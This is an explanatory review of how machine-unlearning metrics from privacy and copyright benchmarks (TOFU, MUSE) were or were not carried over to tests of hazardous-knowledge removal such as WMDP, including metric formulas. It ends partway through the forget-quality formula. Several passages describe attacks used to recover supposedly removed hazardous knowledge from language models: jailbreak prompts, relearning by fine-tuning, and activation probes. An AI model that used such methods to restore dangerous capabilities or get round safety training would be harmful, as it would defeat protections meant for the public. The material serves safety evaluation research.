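# Privacy and copyright unlearning metrics in tests of hazardous-knowledge removal

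## What do compliance-driven and safety-driven unlearning try to achieve?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses something it learned in training, without retraining it from scratch. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside such a model, called parameters or weights, until it predicts a huge body of text well. What the model learns from one document is mixed into the same numbers as everything else, so there is no separate record to delete, as there is when a company removes a customer's row from a database.

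Interest in unlearning began with privacy law. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a joint analysis by computer scientists and legal scholars, dates it to around 2016 and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take the article to cover models trained on the data as well as the data themselves, although that reading is disputed. Even if it is right, scrapping a whole model because one person objects would be extreme when the data of thousands of other people went into it too, so researchers wanted a narrower remedy.

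Compliance-driven and safety-driven unlearning are both defined in terms of two sets of data. The forget set contains the data whose influence should be removed, or texts that represent the knowledge to be removed. The retain set contains data whose influence should be preserved, or that represents abilities the model should keep. An unlearning method takes a trained model and a forget set, often with a retain set as well, and produces an altered model. Evaluating that model requires both sets, because a method can make a model forget by damaging its abilities in general.

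The obvious way to unlearn is to remove the forget set from the training data and train a new model on what remains. The removed data then cannot influence the new model. Many researchers call this the gold standard, and much of the field holds that an unlearned model should match this retrained reference model. But training a large model takes enormous computing resources, and starting again discards all the earlier training. Deletion requests also keep arriving. *MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart. The GDPR allows 30 days for each request, so the company cannot wait and handle both with one retraining run.

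Some methods keep the guarantee with less retraining by organising training so that a deletion requires only part of it to run again. A developer has to plan for this before training begins, however, and Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can add such a scheme to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. Work on language models has therefore focused mostly on approximate methods, which alter the finished model, usually with a little further training.

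### Data that should go and abilities that should go

Compliance-driven unlearning aims to honour privacy, data-protection or copyright claims over particular training data. In the paper on the *TOFU* benchmark, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) give the example of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a language model to stop answering questions about them. Lee and colleagues add a novelist who wants her books removed from a model and a patient who wants a medical record removed. In each case, someone can identify the data in question. The model can keep its general abilities and its knowledge of the patient's disease. For some claims, it may not even matter if the model can still guess the deleted facts. Bogen and colleagues note that when the complaint is that a company used data without consent, inferences based on other people's properly obtained data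 may be unobjectionable.

Safety-driven unlearning aims to stop a model from helping with serious harm, whatever data it learned from. Usually no data owner has a complaint. The texts may be ordinary public scientific papers, and their authors may be happy for a model to have learned from them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, worry about what a malicious user could do with the model. Their main scenario is a company that keeps its model's weights private and sells access to the model. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user may get round the refusals with a cleverly built prompt (a jailbreak) or by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a small body of data) through the company's interface. If the hazardous knowledge has been removed, a user who gets round the refusals gains little.

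In compliance-driven unlearning, the forget set is everything whose influence must be removed, such as a novelist's books, whereas in safety-driven unlearning it is only a sample of the knowledge to be removed. If a model could have learned the same laboratory technique from any of forty papers, erasing the influence of one does not improve safety while the other thirty-nine still teach it. Li and colleagues say that, unlike researchers on copyright or privacy, they do not assume that the unlearning method has access to the test questions, because they want it to remove a whole domain of knowledge from limited examples. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which presents a shared software framework for unlearning tests, makes a similar distinction between fine-grained unlearning, which targets specific training examples, and open-ended unlearning, which targets broader concepts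 or behaviours.

Some researchers use the word unlearning for training a model out of bad behaviour, which Maini and colleagues call behaviour-level unlearning. They deliberately leave it out of their benchmark because they consider aligning models with human values a separate field, and they cover only the kind of unlearning that the right to be forgotten calls for.

Both aims leave some doubt about what to remove. A request to delete someone's photographs, for example, leaves open whether the forget set should include family pictures, or pictures in which the person appears in the background. The problem is harder for safety, because dangerous knowledge can come from documents that are not dangerous themselves. Bogen and colleagues accept that a few items, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, could be hazardous on their own. But they note that a high-school chemistry curriculum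 contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and removing all of high-school chemistry from a model would be excessive.

### Removing influence and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues draw another distinction, which cuts across the first, between removing training data's influence on a model and suppressing content in its outputs. Retraining without the forget set is the clearest example of removal. Suppression covers anything that makes unwanted content less likely to appear, from further training to a filter that checks the model's answers before the user sees them.

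A filter leaves the information in the model's weights. Removing the information does not guarantee different outputs either, because models generalise and can produce something very like what they never saw. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its developers used no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, yet the model can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the training data include people's own snapshots of the character.

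Compliance and safety do not correspond neatly to removal and suppression, because the law can call for either one. A deletion request under the GDPR might concern only the training data, not outputs. In a 2019 case about Google, by contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed the company to keep information out of the search results it showed in the relevant countries, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying data. Copyright claims can also depend on outputs, since a court may ask whether what a model generates is substantially similar to a protected work.

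Safety-driven unlearning does not fit neatly into the scheme. Bogen and colleagues treat tests on hazardous questions as a way to evaluate suppression. This follows from their definitions, because the usual methods do not guarantee that any given document has lost its influence. But Li and colleagues want a model that has no dangerous knowledge to reveal, even after a jailbreak. When safety researchers write of "removing" hazardous knowledge, they mean that the model lacks the ability. This is a stricter goal than making dangerous outputs unlikely, and a different one from erasing the influence of listed documents. Much of the disagreement over metrics comes from using "removing" to mean both eliminating an ability and erasing the influence of documents.

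### Three benchmarks from 2024

Researchers test unlearning methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of data and tasks with agreed scoring methods. Three of them, all from 2024, recur throughout the literature.

Maini and colleagues released TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, in January. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. One pair, for example, gives historical fiction as the genre in which Carmen Montenegro mainly writes. To keep the profiles varied, they fixed attributes such as each author's birthplace, year of birth and parents' occupations beforehand. A researcher first fine-tunes a model on all 200 authors and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them, using an amount of computation that grows only in proportion to the size of the forget set. Because the authors are invented, the researcher knows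 that the model learned about them from the fine-tuning. Producing a retrained reference model takes only a second fine-tuning run, on the authors to be kept. The unlearned model should resemble that reference on questions about the forgotten authors and still do well on questions about the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts about the world.

MUSE, which Lee and colleagues released in July, uses real text. Its news portion consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, and its books portion consists of the Harry Potter novels. The news forget set holds about 0.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the books forget set about 1.1 million. The retain set for news is other BBC articles. For books, it is a fan encyclopedia about the series, so a model has to lose the novels but keep general knowledge of their world. Lee and colleagues started from models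 that had not seen the material and fine-tuned them on it, which again keeps the compute needed for a reference model manageable.

MUSE has six criteria. Three reflect what a data owner would expect: the model should not reproduce the forgotten text word for word, be able to answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three matter to the company that runs the model, which wants to preserve the model's other abilities and needs a method that can handle large forget sets and successive requests.

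WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) came out in March, between the other two. Unlike them, it is an exam. Academics and technical consultants wrote its four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. Publishing dangerous material would have defeated the purpose, so they chose knowledge close to it: precursors, neighbouring topics and components. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed anything a specialist flagged as sensitive.

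The goal is to lower a model's accuracy on these questions while preserving its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation. For forget sets, Li and colleagues gathered the biology papers that the question writers had used and passages about offensive hacking from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They also assembled retain sets on general biology and computing, but used Wikipedia text in their own experiments because their method worked better when the forget and retain texts were clearly different. They tried to unlearn only the biology and cybersecurity material, and used the chemistry questions just for measurement because they were unsure that unlearning chemistry would be worth the damage to a model's general abilities. Researchers apply WMDP to existing models without first fine-tuning them to plant the knowledge,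 so the benchmark has no ready-made counterpart to the reference models of TOFU and MUSE.

Two versions of WMDP are in circulation. The first, announced in the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, has 4,157 questions and an unlearning method called CUT. Li and colleagues later reduced the set to 3,668 questions (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry) and replaced CUT with a simpler method, RMU. This second version appears in the proceedings of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). "WMDP" below means the ICML version.

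### Recurring methods and metrics

Three unlearning methods appear often. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, adjusting the weights so that the model assigns a lower probability to the text in the forget set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as bad answers and lowers their probability, while restraining how far the model drifts from its original state. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. It pushes them towards a large random value on hazardous text, so that later layers can extract little information from them, and keeps them near their original values on harmless text.

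Compliance-driven and safety-driven unlearning mostly use different metrics. On the compliance side, text-overlap scores such as ROUGE-L measure how much of a reference text a model's output reproduces. The truth ratio is the probability a model gives to wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrased right answer. TOFU's forget quality is a statistical test of whether the truth ratios of an unlearned model match those of a retrained reference model. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given text was in its training data, and MUSE's privacy-leakage score compares how well this works on the unlearned model and on the reference model. A method can fail to match the reference model by forgetting too little or by over-unlearning, which means changing the model so much that it assigns the forgotten data a lower probability than a model never trained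 on them would.

Safety evaluators rely mainly on multiple-choice accuracy, which they compare with chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing (25% on four-option questions). Many also test adversarial recovery, in which they try to bring the removed knowledge back and then score the model. They may search for a prompt that draws the knowledge out, or look for traces of it in the model's activations. In relearning, they train the model a little more and ask the same questions again.

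## Which metrics did hazardous-knowledge evaluators take over?

Researchers testing hazardous-knowledge removal adopted very little from TOFU and MUSE. In eight evaluations published between March 2024 and August 2026, no team reported a truth ratio or membership-inference result for hazardous knowledge, or scored its unlearned models against a retrained reference model. All eight teams reported multiple-choice accuracy. Most did not explain why they left out the privacy and copyright metrics. Some gave reasons, but these often supported the test they chose without showing a problem with the others.

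### The order of publication

Li and colleagues published WMDP four months before MUSE, so they cannot have rejected MUSE's privacy-leakage score. They could have used TOFU's truth ratio, since they cite that paper. Text-overlap scores and membership inference were also available, as both are years older than all three benchmarks.

Three more evaluations followed in the autumn of 2024, when all of these scores were available. In September, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examined whether RMU and NPO erase hazardous knowledge or only hide it. In October, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) examined the same question with a different attack. In November, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) focused on prompts that an ordinary user could type.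 Łucki and colleagues left out MUSE's scores but must have known about them, because Yangsibo Huang co-wrote both papers.

In February 2026, *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) each proposed a new unlearning method and tested it on both kinds of benchmark. The last two evaluations are dated 2027 after their conferences but circulated earlier. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027), which first appeared in October 2025, compared twelve methods on WMDP. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027) extended WMDP with new questions and attacks in August 2026.

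The table shows how each team measured the removal of hazardous knowledge. "Adopted" means the team used a metric in its usual form, "adapted" means they changed it, "set aside" means they gave a reason for not relying on it, and "unused" means they left it out without comment. Three teams also ran experiments on TOFU or MUSE, but their entries cover only WMDP.

| Evaluation | Text overlap | Truth ratio | Membership inference | Retrained reference | Multiple-choice accuracy | Adversarial recovery |
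|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (WMDP), March 2024 | Unused | Unused | Unused | Unused | Adopted | Adopted: probes, a small jailbreak test, relearning |
| Łucki and colleagues, September 2024 | Unused | Unused | Unused | Unused, though they call it the gold standard | Adopted | Adopted: five kinds of attack |
| Deeb and Roger, October 2024 | Unused | Unused | Set aside | Set aside as a score; adapted as a control | Adopted | Adapted: training on other facts |
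| Doshi and Stickland, November 2024 | Unused | Unused | Unused | Unused | Adapted: non-answers count as wrong | Adopted: rephrasing, worked examples, unrelated training |
| Fan and colleagues, October 2025 | Adapted: entailment score | Unused | Unused | Unused | Adopted | Adopted: relearning, unrelated training, jailbreaks, compression |
| Fang and colleagues (KUDA), February 2026 | Unused | Unused | Unused | Set aside: unavailable | Adopted | Not among the listed metrics |
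| Li, Zhang and colleagues (AGTAO), February 2026 | Unused | Unused | Unused | Unused | Adopted | Not among the listed metrics |
| Diamant and colleagues, August 2026 | Unused | Unused | Unused | Unused | Adopted | Adopted: highest accuracy under any attack |

The multiple-choice accuracy column combines two procedures that could give the same model quite different scores. Li et al. and Łucki et al. compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and take the highest as its answer, so every question gets an answer even if the model would have refused it. Doshi and Stickland let the model reply and count a refusal or nonsense as wrong, so their scores can fall far below chance. They separately report how often the model is right when it does answer.

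### What did cross over

Relearning is the clearest example of a test that safety researchers took from older work on data deletion. Deeb and Roger trace it to 2020 papers by Aditya Golatkar and colleagues. Li and colleagues list one of those papers among the methods that grew out of privacy concerns. Few language-model researchers were using relearning by early 2024. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed seventeen earlier papers and found only one that used fine-tuning to try to bring knowledge back, and none that used jailbreaks. Six of the eight teams in the table tried to recover hazardous knowledge in some way.

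Deeb and Roger borrowed the test and changed it. Further training on the forgotten material can simply teach it to the model again, so they trained on some of the forgotten facts and tested the model on others that could not be inferred from them. This required unrelated facts. For one of their datasets, they followed TOFU's example and invented the facts, pairing random names with random birth years. They then took a model that had never seen these birth years, trained it on part of the list and tested it on the rest. It scored at most 31.2%, so knowing some of the birth years helped little with the others. No other team in the table comes as close to using a retrained reference model, but Deeb and Roger used this model to check their test and did not examine whether an unlearned model behaved like it.

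Of the borrowed metrics, only the entailment score used by Fan and colleagues resembles a text-overlap score. They had the model answer WMDP questions in its own words, and a second language model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer. The score is the share of replies that do. Unlike ROUGE-L, it compares meaning, so a correct answer still counts if it is worded differently. They took the score from earlier papers, one of which introduced an unlearning method and tested it on TOFU.

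Fan and colleagues adopted the entailment score because a wrong multiple-choice answer can have several causes. In one of their examples, the original model correctly picks option B, while the models unlearned with NPO and RMU both pick D. When asked to answer freely, the NPO model repeats a meaningless string and the RMU model writes an irrelevant phrase. Neither the multiple-choice result alone nor a low entailment score can show whether a model lost one fact or its ability to write, so Fan and colleagues also tested whether the models could still follow instructions and solve arithmetic problems.

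### The reasons evaluators gave

Li and colleagues contrast their work with copyright and privacy unlearning on one point, which is that their unlearning method may not use the test questions. They do not present this rule as an argument against any metric, but it has a consequence for text overlap that they do not mention. In TOFU, the question-and-answer pairs to be forgotten also supply the reference answers for scoring. WMDP's questions are separate from the scientific papers in its biology forget set, so a model could be unable to reproduce any sentence from the papers and still answer the questions.

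Li and colleagues measure the accuracy of a model's answers because an attacker who reaches the model through a company's interface receives its outputs, and perhaps the probabilities behind them, but cannot see its activations. This is a good reason to test outputs, but it does not favour multiple choice over free text, because an attacker would ask open questions and read the replies. Li and colleagues give practical reasons for using multiple choice. It is a common way to test what language models know, and it gives other researchers an automatic score they can use repeatedly while developing a method. These reasons are sensible for a public benchmark, but they do not show that a truth ratio would be misleading, and WMDP's questions already include the wrong answers needed to calculate one.

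A model might refuse a question but still retain the answer, so Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, known as linear probes, to identify the right option from the model's activations. They ran an automated jailbreak on one biology question and one cybersecurity question as well. They criticize TOFU for its content, grouping it with benchmarks that use artificially chosen deletion sets, whereas WMDP tests real information that could help someone cause harm. They do not discuss TOFU's scoring method.

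Of the eight teams, only Deeb and Roger argue directly against compliance-driven metrics. They write that membership inference estimates whether a particular text was in the training data, not whether the model knows a particular fact, and so is "not the relevant metric" for preventing misuse. They also reject comparing the unlearned model's outputs with those of a model that never saw the information. In their view, this comparison measures how inclined a model is to use what it knows, and misses knowledge that the model has but does not show.

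The second objection applies equally to ordinary accuracy, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge by criticising scores on related tasks in the same sentence. They keep accuracy as a metric but measure it after an attack. An evaluator could likewise attack both the unlearned model and a retrained one, then compare the results. The objection is therefore a reason not to rely only on scores taken before an attack, but it doesn't settle whether a retrained model would be a useful comparison.

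Fang and colleagues define successful unlearning as behaviour consistent with that of a retrained model, which they call the golden baseline. They write that no such model is available for WMDP because hazardous knowledge is spread so widely through the training data. They therefore use 25% accuracy, which is chance level, as the ideal on WMDP.

Other safety researchers also kept the older definition after they had stopped measuring it. Łucki and colleagues still call a match with a retrained model the gold standard, but in their own safety test, unlearning fails if even one method recovers substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training on data that reveal little or nothing about the target knowledge. They complain that every unlearning benchmark uses its own criteria but do not explain why they changed the standard themselves. Diamant and colleagues define unlearning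 as removing the influence of training data but measure only what the model can answer. They don't explain what they left out, though they do explain what they added. They say existing benchmarks, including TOFU and WMDP, ask about the forgotten material too directly and test harmless knowledge that is too far from it. To fix the second problem, they wrote 100 safe questions each for biology and cybersecurity on topics close to the hazardous ones.

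Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, a review of what unlearning can do for safety. They say the simple metrics are easy to standardise and useful for tracking progress, but unsuitable for real situations in which safety may depend on unlearning. They argue that evaluators can extract knowledge from a model in many ways, and that focusing too much on a few measures lets other failures go unnoticed.

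The warning from Barez and colleagues applies to plain multiple-choice accuracy as well as privacy metrics, because the measures they list include scores on benchmarks of harmful knowledge, for which they cite WMDP. They list membership inference as an optional metric for uses where privacy and data security are the main concern, and add that making such attacks work well on large language models remains an unsolved problem. If they are right, compliance-driven evaluators face this problem too.

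### The Familiarity case

The best-known warning about a badly chosen unlearning metric comes from a copyright example. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget Harry Potter, using text in which generic words replaced names and terms from the books. They then asked the model to continue passages about Harry Potter and had GPT-4 judge how much knowledge of the books the continuations showed. The unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original on this measure, which they called Familiarity.

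Lynch and colleagues suspected that the Familiarity score was unusually favorable to Eldan and Russinovich's method. A model needs terms specific to Harry Potter to score high, and Eldan and Russinovich had trained theirs to avoid those terms. So Lynch and colleagues wrote trivia questions. Most of the gap between the models disappeared on two-option questions, and the unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions. Probes recovered the answers to easy questions equally well from both models' activations.

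Lynch and colleagues concluded that evaluators should avoid ad hoc metrics, and that adversarial tests matter wherever people rely on unlearning to remove harmful capabilities. The trivia results support them, since a method passed one test by a wide margin and nearly failed another on the same subject. But these results cover only one model and one score, Familiarity, which is a different measure from ROUGE-L and the truth ratio. Which test deserves more trust also depends on the purpose, since a publisher worried about imitation novels might reasonably care about how the model continues a story, while someone worried about bioweapons needs to know whether it can answer questions.

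The warning also applies to multiple-choice tests, because a developer can train a model to pick wrong letters or to refuse. Łucki and colleagues used a standard safety-training method to train one model to refuse questions about hazardous topics. Its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell about as low as that of the unlearned models, so the score did not distinguish unlearning from ordinary refusal training.

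### Papers that use both kinds of benchmark

Researchers do reuse metrics across compliance-driven benchmarks. In OpenUnlearning, Dorna and colleagues added MUSE's privacy-leakage score to TOFU. Li, Zhang and colleagues applied two combined scores of their own to both benchmarks. One averages four measures, including ROUGE-L, of how well a model reproduces the forgotten material, and the other averages the success of three membership-inference attacks. They also report forget quality on TOFU and the privacy-leakage score on MUSE.

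For WMDP, Li, Zhang and colleagues report none of this. They give accuracy on the cybersecurity questions, the overall MMLU score, and accuracy on MMLU's college computer science and computer security questions. Unlike the TOFU and MUSE results, the WMDP results include no retrained model for comparison. They do use ROUGE-L in a worked example, in which the model explains a harmless technical concept from MMLU, to show that useful knowledge survived. They do not explain why the metrics change from one benchmark to the next.

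Fang and colleagues also divide their metrics by benchmark, using MUSE's own three measures of forgetting on MUSE and multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP. Their "retrained" models for MUSE are the original models before fine-tuning on the books or news articles. They treat these as approximately equivalent to retrained models.

The wider literature is just as sharply divided between multiple-choice and free-form tests. Fan and colleagues list the benchmarks that the developers of twelve unlearning methods used to test them. Developers tested seven of the methods on WMDP, always measuring forgetting with multiple-choice questions, and six on TOFU or MUSE, always with free-form answers. Three methods belong to both groups, so their developers switched formats when they switched benchmarks. Fan and colleagues also switch formats in their own experiment on quantization, which compresses a model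 by storing its weights less precisely. They use MUSE's question-answering score on the Harry Potter material and accuracy on WMDP.

They chose WMDP as their main benchmark partly because they were interested in removing abilities. They also found that the fine-tuning TOFU and MUSE require before unlearning already made models substantially worse at following instructions. That is a sound reason to avoid those benchmarks when measuring damage to general abilities, but it doesn't affect whether their forgetting scores would work on WMDP. None of these researchers says they chose metrics out of habit, but the pattern suggests that they mostly adopt a benchmark's scores along with its data.

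None of the eight evaluations includes a privacy-leakage score on WMDP. They are a small part of the literature, so another team may have calculated one. MUSE's formula requires a retrained reference model, which would explain the missing scores if Fang and colleagues are right that no such model is available. The combined membership-inference score that Li, Zhang and colleagues use does not require one, because its target is 0.5, the result of guessing. Calculating it on WMDP would still require two comparable collections of texts, one that the model was trained on and one that it was not.

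## Do text-overlap scores and truth ratios measure hazardous knowledge?

Text-overlap scores are poor measures of hazardous knowledge because they depend on a model's wording, and a dangerous instruction works just as well in other words. Truth ratios come closer because they compare the probabilities that a model gives to right and wrong answers, much as a multiple-choice exam does. Forget quality, the statistic that Maini and colleagues derive from truth ratios, has a more serious weakness, because it can improve enormously while a model still recites the answers it should have lost. These problems are good reasons not to rely on any of the scores alone, but weaker reasons to drop them, because some can register the partial loss of a single fact and others test what a model writes, while multiple-choice accuracy does neither.

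### How text-overlap scores work

ROUGE-L compares a model's output with a reference text by finding their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. Recall is the length of this series divided by the number of words in the reference, precision is the length divided by the number of words in the output, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. Maini and colleagues use recall on TOFU, while Lee and colleagues use F1 to measure verbatim copying on MUSE.

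Suppose the reference answer is "The bridge opened in 1932". If a model answers "The bridge opened in 1954", the date is wrong, but four of the five reference words appear in order, so recall is 0.8. If another model answers "Traffic first crossed it in 1932", the answer is correct, but only "in 1932" matches, so recall is 0.4. F1 also ranks the wrong answer higher, at 0.8 against 0.36. An evaluator who treated low overlap as evidence of knowledge removal would conclude that more had been removed from the second model, although only that model gave the correct date.

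Lee and colleagues use ROUGE-L in two ways. To measure verbatim memorization, they give the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and compare its continuation with the real one. To measure knowledge memorization, they ask the model questions that GPT-4 wrote from excerpts of the text and compare its answers with reference answers. One question is about the MP Stuart McDonald's new position, and the reference answer is "The SNP's new treasurer". Each score is an average over all the examples.

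Short reference answers avoid much of the problem in the bridge example. If the reference is just "1932", recall is 1 for any answer that contains 1932 and 0 for the answer "1954". TOFU's reference answers are full sentences that repeat much of the question, and Dorna and colleagues warn that ROUGE recall on such answers may depend more on the sentence template than on the fact.

In tests by Maini and colleagues, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on questions about fictitious authors before any fine-tuning on them, and Phi-1.5, a smaller model, scored 0.44. Neither model could have known anything about invented people, so the overlap must come from shared phrasing and lucky guesses. After fine-tuning, the scores were 0.98 and 0.87. A model that knows nothing about the fictitious authors therefore scores about 0.4 on this benchmark, and a score near zero suggests that a model has stopped writing ordinary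 answers.

Two other scores depend on exact tokens. Exact memorization is the share of tokens in the reference that a model predicts correctly when it sees all the real tokens before each one. Extraction strength measures how much of the reference an evaluator has to supply before the model can finish it without a mistake:

extraction strength = 1 − k/n

Here n is the number of tokens in the reference, and k is the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model produces all the rest. A model that produces the whole reference without any opening tokens scores 1, and a model that cannot produce even the last token scores 0. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) trace exact memorization to a 2022 paper by Kushal Tirumala and colleagues and extraction strength to a 2021 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues.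 They recommend extraction strength for unlearning because it was the most robust metric when they attacked the models.

The bridge example shows how the two scores differ. If each word is one token, a model that has lost only the year predicts four of the five words correctly, so its exact memorization is 0.8. Its extraction strength is 0, because it does not produce 1932 even when given "The bridge opened in". Extraction strength gives a better result here than ROUGE-L, but the result depends on where the year comes in the sentence. If the reference were "In 1932 the bridge opened", the model could finish the sentence after the first two words, and its extraction strength would be 0.6. The evaluator would have supplied the missing year, so the score would reflect only the model's ability to complete an obvious phrase.

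Exact memorization and extraction strength can differ just as widely in practice. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) unlearned the Harry Potter novels from Llama-2-7B using gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Afterwards, exact memorization was still 0.94, while extraction strength was 0.15. The model nearly always predicted the next token when given the real text up to that point, but it could rarely continue for long without an error. Much of the 0.94 may come from predictable English, since any competent model can guess many of the next words in a novel.

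### Wording matters for copyright, content for hazard

Lee and colleagues measure verbatim memorization because an author who asks for her books to be removed may expect the model not to reproduce them. Copying is part of the harm in this case, so overlap with the original text is direct evidence of harm. She may still object if the model conveys the plot in its own words, but that is a different complaint, which knowledge memorization measures better.

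Someone following instructions needs the right materials, quantities and order, but not any particular phrasing. A recipe that says to bake a loaf for forty minutes at 220 degrees works equally well if a model rewords every sentence. If the model copies the recipe word for word but changes 220 to 120, the overlap is almost complete, but the loaf will be undercooked. Overlap can therefore mislead a safety evaluator, because it can be low when a model gives usable help and high when the help is worthless.

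Tang and Khanna's results on the Harry Potter novels show that lower verbatim recall does not imply less knowledge of the content. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, reduced verbatim memorization to 0.003, compared with 0.36 after gradient difference. On knowledge memorization, which is tested with questions about the books, the two methods were almost level, at 0.34 for SimNPO and 0.33 for gradient difference. An evaluator who looked only at copied text would have thought SimNPO far more thorough. The remaining knowledge need not count as a failure on MUSE, which allows general knowledge of the series to survive, but in a hazardous domain it is exactly what evaluators are looking for.

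WMDP poses a further obstacle because it is unclear how closely its forget set relates to its exam questions. *SHRED* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method that needs no retain set, includes a simple check of their overlap. It searches the forget set for any word of at least seven characters from each question's correct answer. It finds a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. These figures may overstate the overlap, because many of the matches turned out to be coincidences of vocabulary. The check could also miss overlap for some questions because it ignores short words and synonyms.

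If much of the exam depends on knowledge from outside the forget set, a verbatim score on that set is weak evidence of whether the model can pass. The score might also start too low to be useful. TOFU and MUSE fine-tune the model on the text it will later unlearn. Without that step, a model trained on a scientific paper only once or twice may never have been able to recite it. No team in the eight WMDP evaluations gives this reason for omitting verbatim scores, but it is better than most of the reasons they do give.

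For some hazards, however, the exact text matters. A computer exploit and a genetic sequence are both strings of characters, and an error in either can make it useless. Exact memorization and extraction strength would be reasonable tests of whether a model still holds such a string. ROUGE-L would be less suitable, because it can remain high when a few essential characters are wrong. Even for code, a low score would not be conclusive, because two programs can do the same thing without sharing many lines.

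### The truth ratio

Maini and colleagues designed the truth ratio to detect a model that no longer repeats an answer but still assigns it a higher probability than false ones. For each question, they had GPT-4 paraphrase the right answer and write five wrong answers in a similar form. If the right answer gives an author's genre as historical fiction, for example, a wrong one might give it as romance. The evaluator feeds the model each answer and records the probability the model assigns to it, so the model does not have to write anything.

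A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, so long answers have very small probabilities even when every token is likely. Five tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give a product of about 0.03. To compare answers of different lengths, Maini and colleagues raise each answer's probability to the power of one divided by its number of tokens, which in this case brings it back to 0.5. The truth ratio for a question q is then:

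R(q) = [ (1/m) × Σ P(wᵢ | q)^(1/|wᵢ|) ] ÷ P(r | q)^(1/|r|)

Here w₁ to wₘ are the wrong answers, r is the paraphrased right answer, and vertical bars around an answer denote its length in tokens. If the wrong answers average 0.10 and the right answer has 0.40, the ratio is 0.25. If unlearning lowers the right answer to 0.10, the ratio rises to 1, and the model no longer gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong answers' average. A ratio above 1 means that the model gives the wrong answers a higher probability on average.

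The truth ratio uses a paraphrase of the right answer because fine-tuning teaches a model one particular wording, whose probability may be inflated. Scoring that wording could overstate how well the model has learned the fact. The paraphrase makes the truth ratio more suitable for hazardous knowledge than ROUGE-L, since a model that has learned the fact should give the right answer a higher probability than wrong answers even in an unfamiliar wording.

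A ratio also has the drawback that it stays the same when every probability falls by the same factor. If unlearning divides every probability by ten, so that the right answer has 0.04 and the wrong ones average 0.01, the ratio is still 0.25. This is useful if the model has only become less likely to discuss the subject, because the ratio shows that it can still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But the ratio does not show whether the model can still write a sensible sentence.

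Researchers use several versions of the truth ratio, and some of them rise when others fall. Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temper-Then-Tilt* that earlier papers often use the same name for the original ratio and an inverted version that Maini and colleagues use to measure retained knowledge. Dorna and colleagues changed the formula again to measure how much a model knows. They also describe a privacy version, which is highest when right and wrong answers are equally probable. The table applies all four versions to the example above.

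| Version | Right answer 0.40, wrong answers 0.10 | Both 0.10 | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: wrong ÷ right | 0.25 | 1 | The model favours wrong answers |
| Inverted: 1 − original, with a minimum of 0 | 0.75 | 0 | The model favours the right answer |
| Knowledge version: right ÷ (right + wrong) | 0.80 | 0.50 | The model favours the right answer |
| Privacy version: smaller ÷ larger | 0.25 | 1 | The model favours neither |

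A safety evaluator would need to choose carefully between the privacy and knowledge versions of the truth ratio. The privacy version falls again once a model starts to prefer wrong answers, so a model that confidently gives false instructions could get the same score as one that gives correct instructions. The knowledge version gives these two models different scores.

### Forget quality

Forget quality turns many truth ratios into a single comparison with the retrained reference model. The evaluator calculates a truth ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two collections of values. For any value x, let F(x) be the share of questions whose truth ratio is x or less. The test finds the largest gap between the two models:

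D = the maximum over x of | F_unlearned(x) − F_reference(x) |

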